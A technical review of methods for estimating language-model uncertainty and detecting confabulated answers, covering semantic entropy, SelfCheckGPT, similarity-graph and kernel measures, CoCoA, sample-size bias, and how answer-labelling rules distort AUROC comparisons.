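Kuhn and colleagues tested open models from Meta's OPT family with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, and 8,000 from TriviaQA, where it relies on what it learned in training. They mostly drew ten samples per question and marked an answer correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

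With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for length-normalised entropy over strings. The advantage on CoQA nearly disappeared when the researchers required an exact match with the reference, which reduced both methods' scores to about 0.67. OATML later found errors in how the code handled tokens and reports that they made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

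The number of groups alone helps predict whether the model's answer is correct. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings for questions the model answered correctly and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues studied a narrower kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, so sampling again may well produce a different one. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. The researchers withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

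For each question they drew ten sentence-length samples at a temperature of 1, and one more answer at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4 marked only this last answer, comparing it with the reference answer. They used the entropy of the ten samples as a warning that the model might get the question wrong, and tested how well it predicted whether the separate answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

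| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, weighted | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one. Average scores for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it has no training stage.

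The gain of 0.10 over string entropy is much larger than the 0.02 or 0.03 in the 2023 paper. Longer answers probably explain part of the difference, since a sentence allows more paraphrases than a short phrase, but the formula and models also changed, and the code was corrected. AUROC here covers every kind of mistake, so answers that the model gets wrong in every sample lower the method's score, although it was never meant to detect them.

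### Splitting a biography into claims

If only one of ten claims in a biography is wrong, a single entropy for the whole text would not show which one. Resampling each sentence doesn't solve this. After the same opening, one sample may continue with the person's family and another with their career, so the entropy would reflect the order of topics rather than uncertainty about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues instead use a language model to list the factual claims in a biography written by GPT-4 and to write, for each claim, six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then gives three new short answers to each question. The researchers add the original claim to these three answers, compute discrete semantic entropy over the four, and average the result over the claim's six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contain phrases such as "not available" or "unknown",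 they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

In an invented example, the claim being checked is that a certain architect was born in Leeds. One question might be "In which city was the architect born?" If the three new answers are all "Leeds", the entropy for that question is zero. If they are "York", "Hull" and "Leeds", the original claim and the three answers form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04 nats.

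The test used 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) adapted to this task and asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate when the researchers discarded the most suspicious 20% or more of the claims. The test was small and used only one model, and the main source of error was how the questions were written. A question may miss the doubtful part of a claim, and then consistent answers are little evidence that this part is true.

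### Choosing a temperature

A lower temperature makes the samples more alike and so usually reduces semantic entropy. If it affects all questions alike, their ranking by entropy stays the same. At very low temperatures, nearly all samples agree, and *Generating with Confidence* (2023) predicts that sampling-based measures will not work at all. At very high temperatures, the samples stop making sense.

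Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5 on both datasets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and the entailment model grouped only 61 percent of a hand-checked sample correctly, compared with over 92 percent at lower temperatures. Newer models seem to tolerate higher temperatures. In one comparison from *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4. *HACK* (2025) found that more of the wrong answers from Mistral models looked certain at 0.5 than at 1. The 0.5 optimum is probably specific to OPT, and a temperature near 1 is a better starting point for current models.

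Raising the temperature does not always create useful variation. In *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), all ten answers fell into one group for 40 percent of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share was 62 percent at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38 percent at 1.5. Semantic entropy is zero for all these questions, so it cannot rank them.

Liu attributes most of this to training on human preferences. With the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 1 percent of questions, compared with 28.5 percent for the version trained to follow instructions. The figure was 5.5 percent for a Llama model and 1 percent for Mistral 7B, so the problem depends heavily on the model and its training. The percentages also depend on the grouping rule. Liu mainly grouped answers by shared word pairs, and grouping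 by embedding similarity instead raised the overall figure from 40 to 79 percent.

A different approach is to fit the temperature to data. The share of samples in a group can serve as a confidence value, such as 0.7 for Canberra, and these values can be tested for calibration. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that the usual fixed temperatures gave poorly calibrated values. They then chose the temperature that best fitted the tokens of known answers on a separate set of questions. The fitted temperature improved both calibration and AUROC, and did better than more elaborate corrections that adjust each token separately. Taking the final answer from the groups also worked better than generating it separately,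 which is what Farquhar and colleagues did.

The weighted version also requires checking that the log-probabilities match the sampling temperature. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically report log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, even when the samples were generated at another temperature. Someone who samples at 0.5 would then weight the answers with probabilities from a different distribution. Discrete semantic entropy doesn't have this problem.

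### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that merging distinct meanings into one group makes the entropy too low, and splitting paraphrases across groups makes it too high. In the Canberra example, merging Sydney with Canberra would reduce the entropy from 0.80 to 0.33 nats. Treating the three wordings of Canberra as different answers would raise it to 1.47 nats, the entropy over strings.

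Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise entailment. It agreed with human judgments on about 93 percent of 300 TriviaQA samples and 95 percent of 300 CoQA samples. Farquhar and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entailed the other, because its judgments of full sentences agreed well with human raters' judgments. They used DeBERTa for the biographies, where the answers were short.

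McCabe and colleagues compared how well an entailment model, an updated DeBERTa, and GPT-4o-mini judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They used 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person had grouped 100 answers to each question by meaning. Where the answers had several meanings, DeBERTa agreed with the person on 85 percent of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84 percent. Where all the answers had one meaning, the figures were 89 and 80 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on another measure of agreement in both cases, but they chose the entailment model because it was cheaper.

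Entailment models have more trouble comparing answers of unequal length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested an entailment model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much shorter than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital. The average similarity score was only 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement. General-purpose embeddings had the opposite fault, with an average similarity of 0.91 between an original answer and a version in which only the key fact had been changed.

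Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers. They sampled answers from a Llama model and had another model grade them against reference answers. They then trained the encoder to treat two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. On 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images, the encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. It also reduced the time for comparing 20 answers from over a second to about 0.03 seconds, because it processes each answer once instead of processing each pair.

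The size of that gain depends on a weak baseline. Semantic entropy with the standard entailment model scored 0.577 on TriviaQA in this study, while Cao and colleagues measured 0.82 and 0.83 for two other models. The study still shows that the comparison step can ruin the measure, so anyone who gets a poor result for semantic entropy should inspect the groups before reporting it.

#### Including the question

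Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers before testing for entailment, because "Paris" does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" on its own but does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Answers that seem equivalent elsewhere can also differ in the context of a question. OATML describes a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same, although only "brain" is the right answer to which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

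Including the question has a modest measured benefit. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without it, the average AUROC of a related measure fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The AUROC fell in all 18 combinations, so the effect seems real, and including the question adds little overhead. McCabe and colleagues left the question out, and their setup shows that a good entailment model can often work without it on short answers.

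#### The order of the answers

Sameness of meaning should be transitive, so if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C. An entailment model's judgments may not be transitive, and the entropy can then depend on the order of the answers. For example, a model might classify "1998" and "October 1998" as equivalent, and also "October 1998" and "1 October 1998", but not "1998" and "1 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, "October 1998" joins its group and "1 October 1998" starts a second one, so the discrete entropy is 0.64 nats. If "October 1998" comes first, both of the others join its group and the entropy is zero.

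Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on order but noticed no problem in practice, because most of their answers were clearly the same or clearly different. Some later methods compare an answer with more than the first member of a group. *HEDGE* (2025) merges all answers connected by a chain of mutual entailments, which makes the order irrelevant, and filters out contradictions to keep answers with opposite meanings apart. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any member, then breaks up large groups. One can check for order dependence with little compute by shuffling the samples and grouping them again.

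#### Answers that differ in detail

Some answers agree without being equivalent. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Entropy over strings got this case right because the wording hardly varied.

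A looser rule would merge "1998" with "1 October 1998". For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But under this rule "1998" also matches "3 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998", so the grouping again depends on the order of the answers. How much detail should count depends on the use. The year is enough for a quiz, but a contract may need the day.

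Answers that partly overlap are even harder to group. If one answer lists France and Spain and another lists France and Italy, neither entails the other, so semantic entropy treats them as no more alike than two answers with nothing in common. Grouping has to count each pair as the same or different, whereas graded similarity can score this pair as partly similar.

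## Degrees of agreement, combined scores and the number of samples

Graded similarity rates how alike two answers are with a number, usually between 0 and 1, instead of a yes-or-no test. Most such measures need only the model's text output and a second, smaller model to compare the texts.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score each sentence of a long answer by how well other samples support it. The model writes a main answer, then N more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample Sⁿ contradicts sentence rᵢ, and the score is the average:

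S(i) = (1/N) Σ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

If a sentence gives an architect's birthplace as Leeds, and the probabilities for four samples are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is their average, 0.5. Another version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The version that needs the least compute counts words across all the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word.

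The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding those sentences, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are wrong. It also shows the correlation between each method's passage scores and the annotators'. The three sampling versions used 20 samples.

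| Method | Needs from the model | Precision-recall area | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | nothing | 0.730 | none |
| Mean negative log-probability | token probabilities | 0.832 | 0.57 |
| Least likely token | token probabilities | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word in the samples | text | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | text | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| Prompted language model | text | 0.934 | 0.78 |

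With 20 samples, the prompted version requires about 160 extra calls per passage, since a passage has about eight sentences. Using four samples instead lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. Using token probabilities from a different model, LLaMA 30B, worked much worse, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.36.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. Samples are therefore a fairly good substitute for a reference text.

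### Similarity graphs

The measures in *Generating with Confidence* compare every pair of answers and treat the answers as points in a graph, with links weighted by similarity. For each pair, an entailment model gives a probability in each direction, and the link's weight w is the average of the two.

Suppose a model gives three answers about a launch date: "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998". Each full date entails the year with probability 1, and the year entails each full date with probability 0.2, so each of these pairs has a weight of 0.6. The two full dates contradict each other, so their pair has a weight of 0.

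| | "1998" | "1 October 1998" | "3 May 1998" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| "3 May 1998" | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree (column total) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The degree d of an answer is its total similarity to all m answers, including itself. Dividing by m gives a confidence for each answer, and the average shortfall from 1 gives an uncertainty for the question:

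confidence(j) = dⱼ / m

uncertainty = 1 − (Σ dⱼ) / m²

The year has a higher confidence (0.73) than either full date (0.53), which is reasonable because both full dates support the year. The uncertainty is 1 − 5.4/9, or 0.40. It would be 0 for three identical answers and 0.67 for three unrelated ones.

The eigenvalue score estimates the number of meanings without assigning answers to groups. Let W be the matrix of weights, D the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, and I the identity matrix. The normalised graph Laplacian is

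L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

If every weight is 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Intermediate weights produce intermediate eigenvalues λ, and the score adds up how far each falls below 1:

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

The eigenvalues in the example are 0, 0.375 and 0.920, so the score is 1 + 0.625 + 0.080, or about 1.70 meanings. Strict grouping would count three meanings. A third measure, eccentricity, is each answer's distance from the centre when the eigenvectors of L are used as coordinates.

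The experiments used 20 samples per question from four models. With LLaMA 13B on TriviaQA, answering only the half of the questions with the lowest degree-based uncertainty raised accuracy from 62 to about 90 percent. Averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy was 85.3 percent for the degree score, 85.0 for the eigenvalue score and 79.2 for semantic entropy, with 87.0 as the maximum. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy did slightly better, at 94.0 percent against 93.1.

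The definition of similarity mattered more than the choice of graph measure. One model, asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, gave ten answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Few of the answers contradicted one another, so a score that treats the absence of contradiction as similarity indicated low uncertainty. A score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty, because the answers did not support one another.

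### Kernel language entropy and nearest neighbours

Nikitin and colleagues introduced kernel language entropy in 2024 to compute an entropy directly from a similarity graph. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, each direction of a pair adds 1 to the link's weight for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for contradiction. The method uses the plain Laplacian L = D − W and turns it into a heat kernel:

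K = exp(−tL)

The name comes from the equation for heat spreading through a network for a time t. Similar answers exchange heat quickly and become hard to tell apart. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues sum to 1, the method computes their entropy, known as the von Neumann entropy:

H(K) = −Σ λₖ ln λₖ

According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a fully connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and low entropy, while one with many disconnected groups has several large eigenvalues and high entropy. At the recommended t of 0.3, the three dates have an entropy of about 0.98 nats, compared with 1.10 for three contradictory answers. But three equivalent answers still have an entropy of 0.73 nats, and ten equivalent answers have 0.15. The values depend on t and the number of samples, so they are useful mainly for ranking questions sampled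 in the same way.

Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, from Nguyen and colleagues in 2025, skips the graph. It adds up each answer's similarities f to all n answers, giving extra influence to the closest ones, and averages the results:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(dᵢ, dⱼ) / τ)

A smaller τ makes the closest answers count for more. With τ at 1, three identical answers score −2.10 and three completely dissimilar ones score −1.55, so again only the order of the scores is meaningful. The recommended f measures word overlap, which avoids the entailment model but makes the score sensitive to wording. Both methods can reproduce semantic entropy with suitable settings, though researchers normally use others.

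All these measures assume that answers are more likely to be correct when they agree with each other. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao et al. (2025) tested versions of this assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and database queries, and found that it commonly held.

### Combining confidence with consistency

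A single output's probability doesn't take the other answers into account. Graded similarity does, but it doesn't use the probabilities that the model assigned. Vashurin and colleagues combine the two using minimum Bayes risk, a principle from machine translation. Each pair of outputs has a loss, and the best output, y*, is the one with the lowest average loss against outputs drawn from the model. The average loss of y* can also serve as an uncertainty score.

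If the loss is 1 whenever two strings differ, the score is 1 − p(y* | x), the quantity behind greedy likelihood scoring. If the loss is one minus the similarity s, the score measures how far M samples differ from the chosen output. The method, CoCoA, multiplies this average by an uncertainty u computed from the output's own token probabilities:

CoCoA = u(y* | x) × (1/M) Σ (1 − s(y*, yᵢ))

Suppose "Canberra." has a negative log-likelihood of 0.56, and seven of ten samples agree with it completely while three do not agree at all. The average disagreement is 0.3, so the score is 0.56 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them. Comparing the samples only with y* also worked better than averaging over all pairs, presumably because the aim is to judge that one output.

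The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 matches a perfect ordering.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Perplexity | 0.381 | 0.386 | 0.369 |
| Consistency alone | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
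| CoCoA with sequence likelihood | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.454 | 0.481 | 0.387 |

Multiplying sequence likelihood, perplexity or mean token entropy by consistency improved each measure for all three models on all three tasks. The gain over consistency alone was small for question answering and large for summarisation, where consistency was almost useless with this model.

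These figures come from the final version of the paper. In that version, perplexity, which normalises for length, beats sequence likelihood in three of the nine combinations of model and task, down from eight in the first version. It loses on question answering with every model. This agrees with what Aichberger and colleagues found for short answers.

### When every sample agrees

When all the samples match the output, the second factor is close to zero, and multiplying by it brings the score close to zero however improbable the output was. Semantic entropy is exactly zero in this case. Neither score can do much to separate consistent errors from consistent answers that are correct.

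*Semantic Energy* uses the logits instead, because the softmax discards their overall level. Two candidate tokens with logits of 10 and 5 get probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do two with logits of 2 and −3. The paper's hypothesis is that high logits show that the model saw plenty of similar text in training. It defines a token's energy as its negative logit, averages this over the Tᵢ tokens of each answer, and adds up the averages for a group C of answers with one meaning:

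U(C) = (1/n) Σ_{i in C} (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ −z(yₜ)

Here n is the number of samples and z(yₜ) is the logit of the chosen token. Lower energy means less uncertainty, and the score varies between questions even when all the samples fall into one group.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA (Chinese) | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
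| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, CSQA (Chinese) | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy gives every question with one group the same score, so its AUROC on those questions is always 0.5 and the average gain is 0.13. The method's AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 are still weak. Semantic entropy was also the only baseline, although sequence likelihood and perplexity do vary between these questions and might work equally well. The theory also has a gap, because the method relies on the overall level of the logits, which training does not directly fix. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. The method also needs raw logits, because log-probabilities don't preserve their overall level.

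*Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) addresses the same problem by sampling answers from several models of similar size. It measures how much less alike answers are when they come from different models than when they come from the same model.

### Why a few samples underestimate entropy

Entropy calculated from ten samples underestimates, on average, the entropy that unlimited sampling would give. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, giving an entropy of zero, and differ half the time, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. With ten samples, the average estimate is 0.64.

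The error is larger when there are many rare meanings. If a meaning has a 5 percent probability, ten samples will miss it about 60 percent of the time, and the usual formula then gives it a probability of zero. McCabe and colleagues calculate that, if meaning frequencies follow a typical skewed pattern, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four meanings. The bias is greatest for questions with the most varied answers.

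Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. The Good-Turing method uses the number of species seen exactly once, f₁, because many single sightings suggest that more species remain unseen. For n samples containing k meanings, it estimates the coverage of the sample and the total number of meanings, which McCabe and colleagues call the semantic alphabet size:

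coverage = 1 − f₁/n

alphabet size = k / coverage

In the earlier Canberra example, seven samples named Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne. Only Melbourne appears once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated alphabet size is 3.3. The Chao-Shen estimator then multiplies each observed share p̂ by the coverage C, and gives more weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

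H = −Σ C p̂ ln(C p̂) / (1 − (1 − C p̂)ⁿ)

This raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. The Good-Turing estimate fails when every sample has a different meaning, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues use the eigenvalue score in that case, and otherwise take the larger of the two estimates of alphabet size. Their hybrid entropy replaces C in the formula with k divided by the resulting alphabet size. This substitution is approximate because Good-Turing coverage estimates the total probability of the meanings already seen, which equals the share of meanings seen only if all meanings are equally likely.

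They compared estimates from ten samples with the semantic entropy of 100 samples. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. POTATO is their set of questions with several right answers.

| Dataset and model | Usual formula | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Mistral 7B | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
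| BioASQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| POTATO, Phi-3.5 3.8B | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations, but its error was still considerable. A mean squared error of 0.80 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 nats, which is more than the entropy of the Canberra example. The reference value comes from a finite sample, so it may be somewhat low.

### Probability outside the sample

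With token probabilities, one can calculate how much probability the sample has missed. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, add up the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample A and subtract the total from 1:

P(unseen | x) = 1 − Σ p(s | x), summed over the strings s in A

The calculation has to include the token that ends an answer. In their example, a model begins its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answers "vatican" and "vatican city" therefore have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for unseen answers. Without the end token, "vatican" would be assigned a probability of 0.8, and the two answers would add up to an impossible 1.12. Length-normalised values are also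 unsuitable here because they can add up to more than 1.

On 500 TriviaQA questions with Falcon 40B, the unseen probability predicted errors about as well as predictive entropy, even with one sample, although in that case it is just one minus the sampled answer's likelihood. It also counts strings rather than meanings, so unseen paraphrases of Canberra count as uncertainty. If a model splits all its probability evenly between two answers and both appear in the sample, the unseen probability is zero. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses this uncertainty and suggest adding it to entropy estimates rather than replacing them.

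### Getting more from ten answers

Random sampling wastes part of a small budget on repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30 to 50 percent of ten samples were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens. They instead take the ten candidates from beam search, which are all different, and weight each by its share of their total probability. The weighted dissimilarity to the chosen answer y* is

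U = Σ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y*)), with wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σ p(bⱼ | x)

where b₁ to b_M are the candidates. Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. The error from this is at most the probability those answers hold. The typical random error of M ordinary samples is at most 1/(2√M), or 0.158 for ten samples. If the ten beams cover more than 84.2 percent of the probability, they are therefore guaranteed to do better by mean squared error. Only 22.7 percent of 2,000 TriviaQA questions met this condition, but it is a cautious one, and beam search can do better without it.

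Averaged over six datasets, beam search raised the score of plain dissimilarity for all six models tested. The scores are on the same scale as CoCoA's results. The score rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B. Three to five beams were enough for the method to work well. The advantage of beam search disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, and the method needs token probabilities. Sequence likelihood can also be a better signal than consistency. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, it scored 0.292, while dissimilarity with beam search scored 0.252.

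### Predicting the sampled score from hidden states

With white-box access, one can avoid almost all repeated sampling. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that take the model's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes while processing text) as input and predict whether semantic entropy would be high. Training a probe requires sampling many answers to a set of questions, but no one has to mark the answers right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one output and negligible extra computation. They reported that their probes transferred to new datasets better than probes trained to predict correctness, though semantic entropy computed from samples was generally more accurate.

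Vashurin and colleagues apply the same idea to consistency. In their CoCoA Light variant, they train a small neural network on hidden states from the model's middle layers to predict how much the samples would differ from the greedy output. For question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, predicted consistency alone scored 0.390, and sampled consistency scored 0.437. Multiplying each by the sequence likelihood score nearly eliminated the difference, giving 0.449 with predicted consistency and 0.451 with sampled consistency. For translation, the combined scores were 0.502 with predicted consistency and 0.519 with sampled consistency.

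Such predictors are less certain to work well on unfamiliar questions. McCabe and colleagues cite later work arguing that internal signals of truthfulness are hard to generalise, so a probe needs testing on the kind of question it will be used for. Even a probe that predicted the sampled score perfectly would detect errors only as well as that score does.

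## Testing the measures and choosing between them

Published results for the same measure can differ widely, as they do for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Differences in models and comparison methods explain some of this gap, and differences in the test can too, especially in the rule for deciding which answers are right.

### The test procedure

A researcher starts with questions that have known answers and has the model write one main answer to each, usually with greedy decoding or a very low temperature. Sampling-based measures also need extra answers to each question, commonly ten at a temperature of 1. The researcher labels each main answer right or wrong, computes the uncertainty scores without using the labels, and checks how well the scores predict the labels.

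Besides AUROC and calibration error, we can report the accuracy gained by abstaining, or declining to answer the most uncertain questions. In the earlier AUROC example, three right answers had uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong answers had 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows how accuracy changes as the system answers fewer of these questions.

| Answers given | Accuracy with these scores | Accuracy with a perfect ordering |
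|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 80% | 87% |

The average is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Abstaining at random would leave accuracy at about 60 percent, so these scores achieve (80.3 − 60) / (87 − 60), or about 75 percent, of the possible gain. The results for CoCoA and beam search are reported on a scale of this kind. The raw average depends heavily on the model's accuracy, so it is suitable for comparing two scores on the same set of answers but not for comparing two models.

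### How the labels can decide the winner

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers use automatic rules. Many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from research on summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that series, recall is the share of the reference's words, and the F1 score combines them:

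F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as right if its F1 score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" scores 1, "The capital is Canberra" scores 0.4, and "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra" scores 0.2. All three are right, but the second fails the 0.5 threshold and the third fails both. If the reference is instead "Canberra is the capital", the wrong answer "Sydney is the capital" scores 0.75 and passes both.

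Random labelling errors do limited harm. Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels, a the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, both among right answers and among wrong ones, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every measure's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the measures stays the same.

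The ranking of uncertainty measures can change when a property of the answers, such as length, affects both the correctness labels and the uncertainty scores. Sequence likelihood gives long answers high uncertainty, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. When ROUGE-L rejects a long answer that is correct, the evaluation counts it as an error that sequence likelihood detected. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such shared bias systematically distorts AUROC. It also tests the effect of length with seven labelling rules, eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets.

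Changing only the labelling rule changed which methods did best. Answer length, used by itself as an uncertainty score, was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and language model judgments agreed best with their marks. No single threshold made the overlap rules reliable, because the best value depended on the task and how wordy the answers were. Using recall alone removes the penalty for long answers, but a model can then pass by listing several guesses.

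In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) show how much a measure's AUROC can depend on the way answers are labelled correct or incorrect. They labelled the same answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the average AUROC over three question-answering datasets for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. EigenScore and effective rank are computed from the model's hidden states.

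| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, model judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

For both models, a measure based on hidden states scores highest when answers are graded by word overlap, and semantic entropy scores highest when a model judges them. The largest drop was in the score for perplexity with Mistral on real search queries, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9 percent drop, but it divides the difference by the lower figure. The drop is 31 percent of the starting value.

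The judge's labels were closer to human opinion. On 200 of Mistral's answers, people agreed with 74 percent of the errors the judge flagged and 40 percent of those ROUGE-L flagged. The researchers chose this sample to represent cases where the two disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. In another test, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which leaves the facts unchanged. With overlap labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on search queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

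Adding five example answers to the prompt reduced the problem for Llama, probably because its answers then had the same short form as the references. Perplexity scored 0.783 under word overlap and 0.784 under the judge. For Mistral, it still scored 0.806 and 0.645.

#### Length as a baseline

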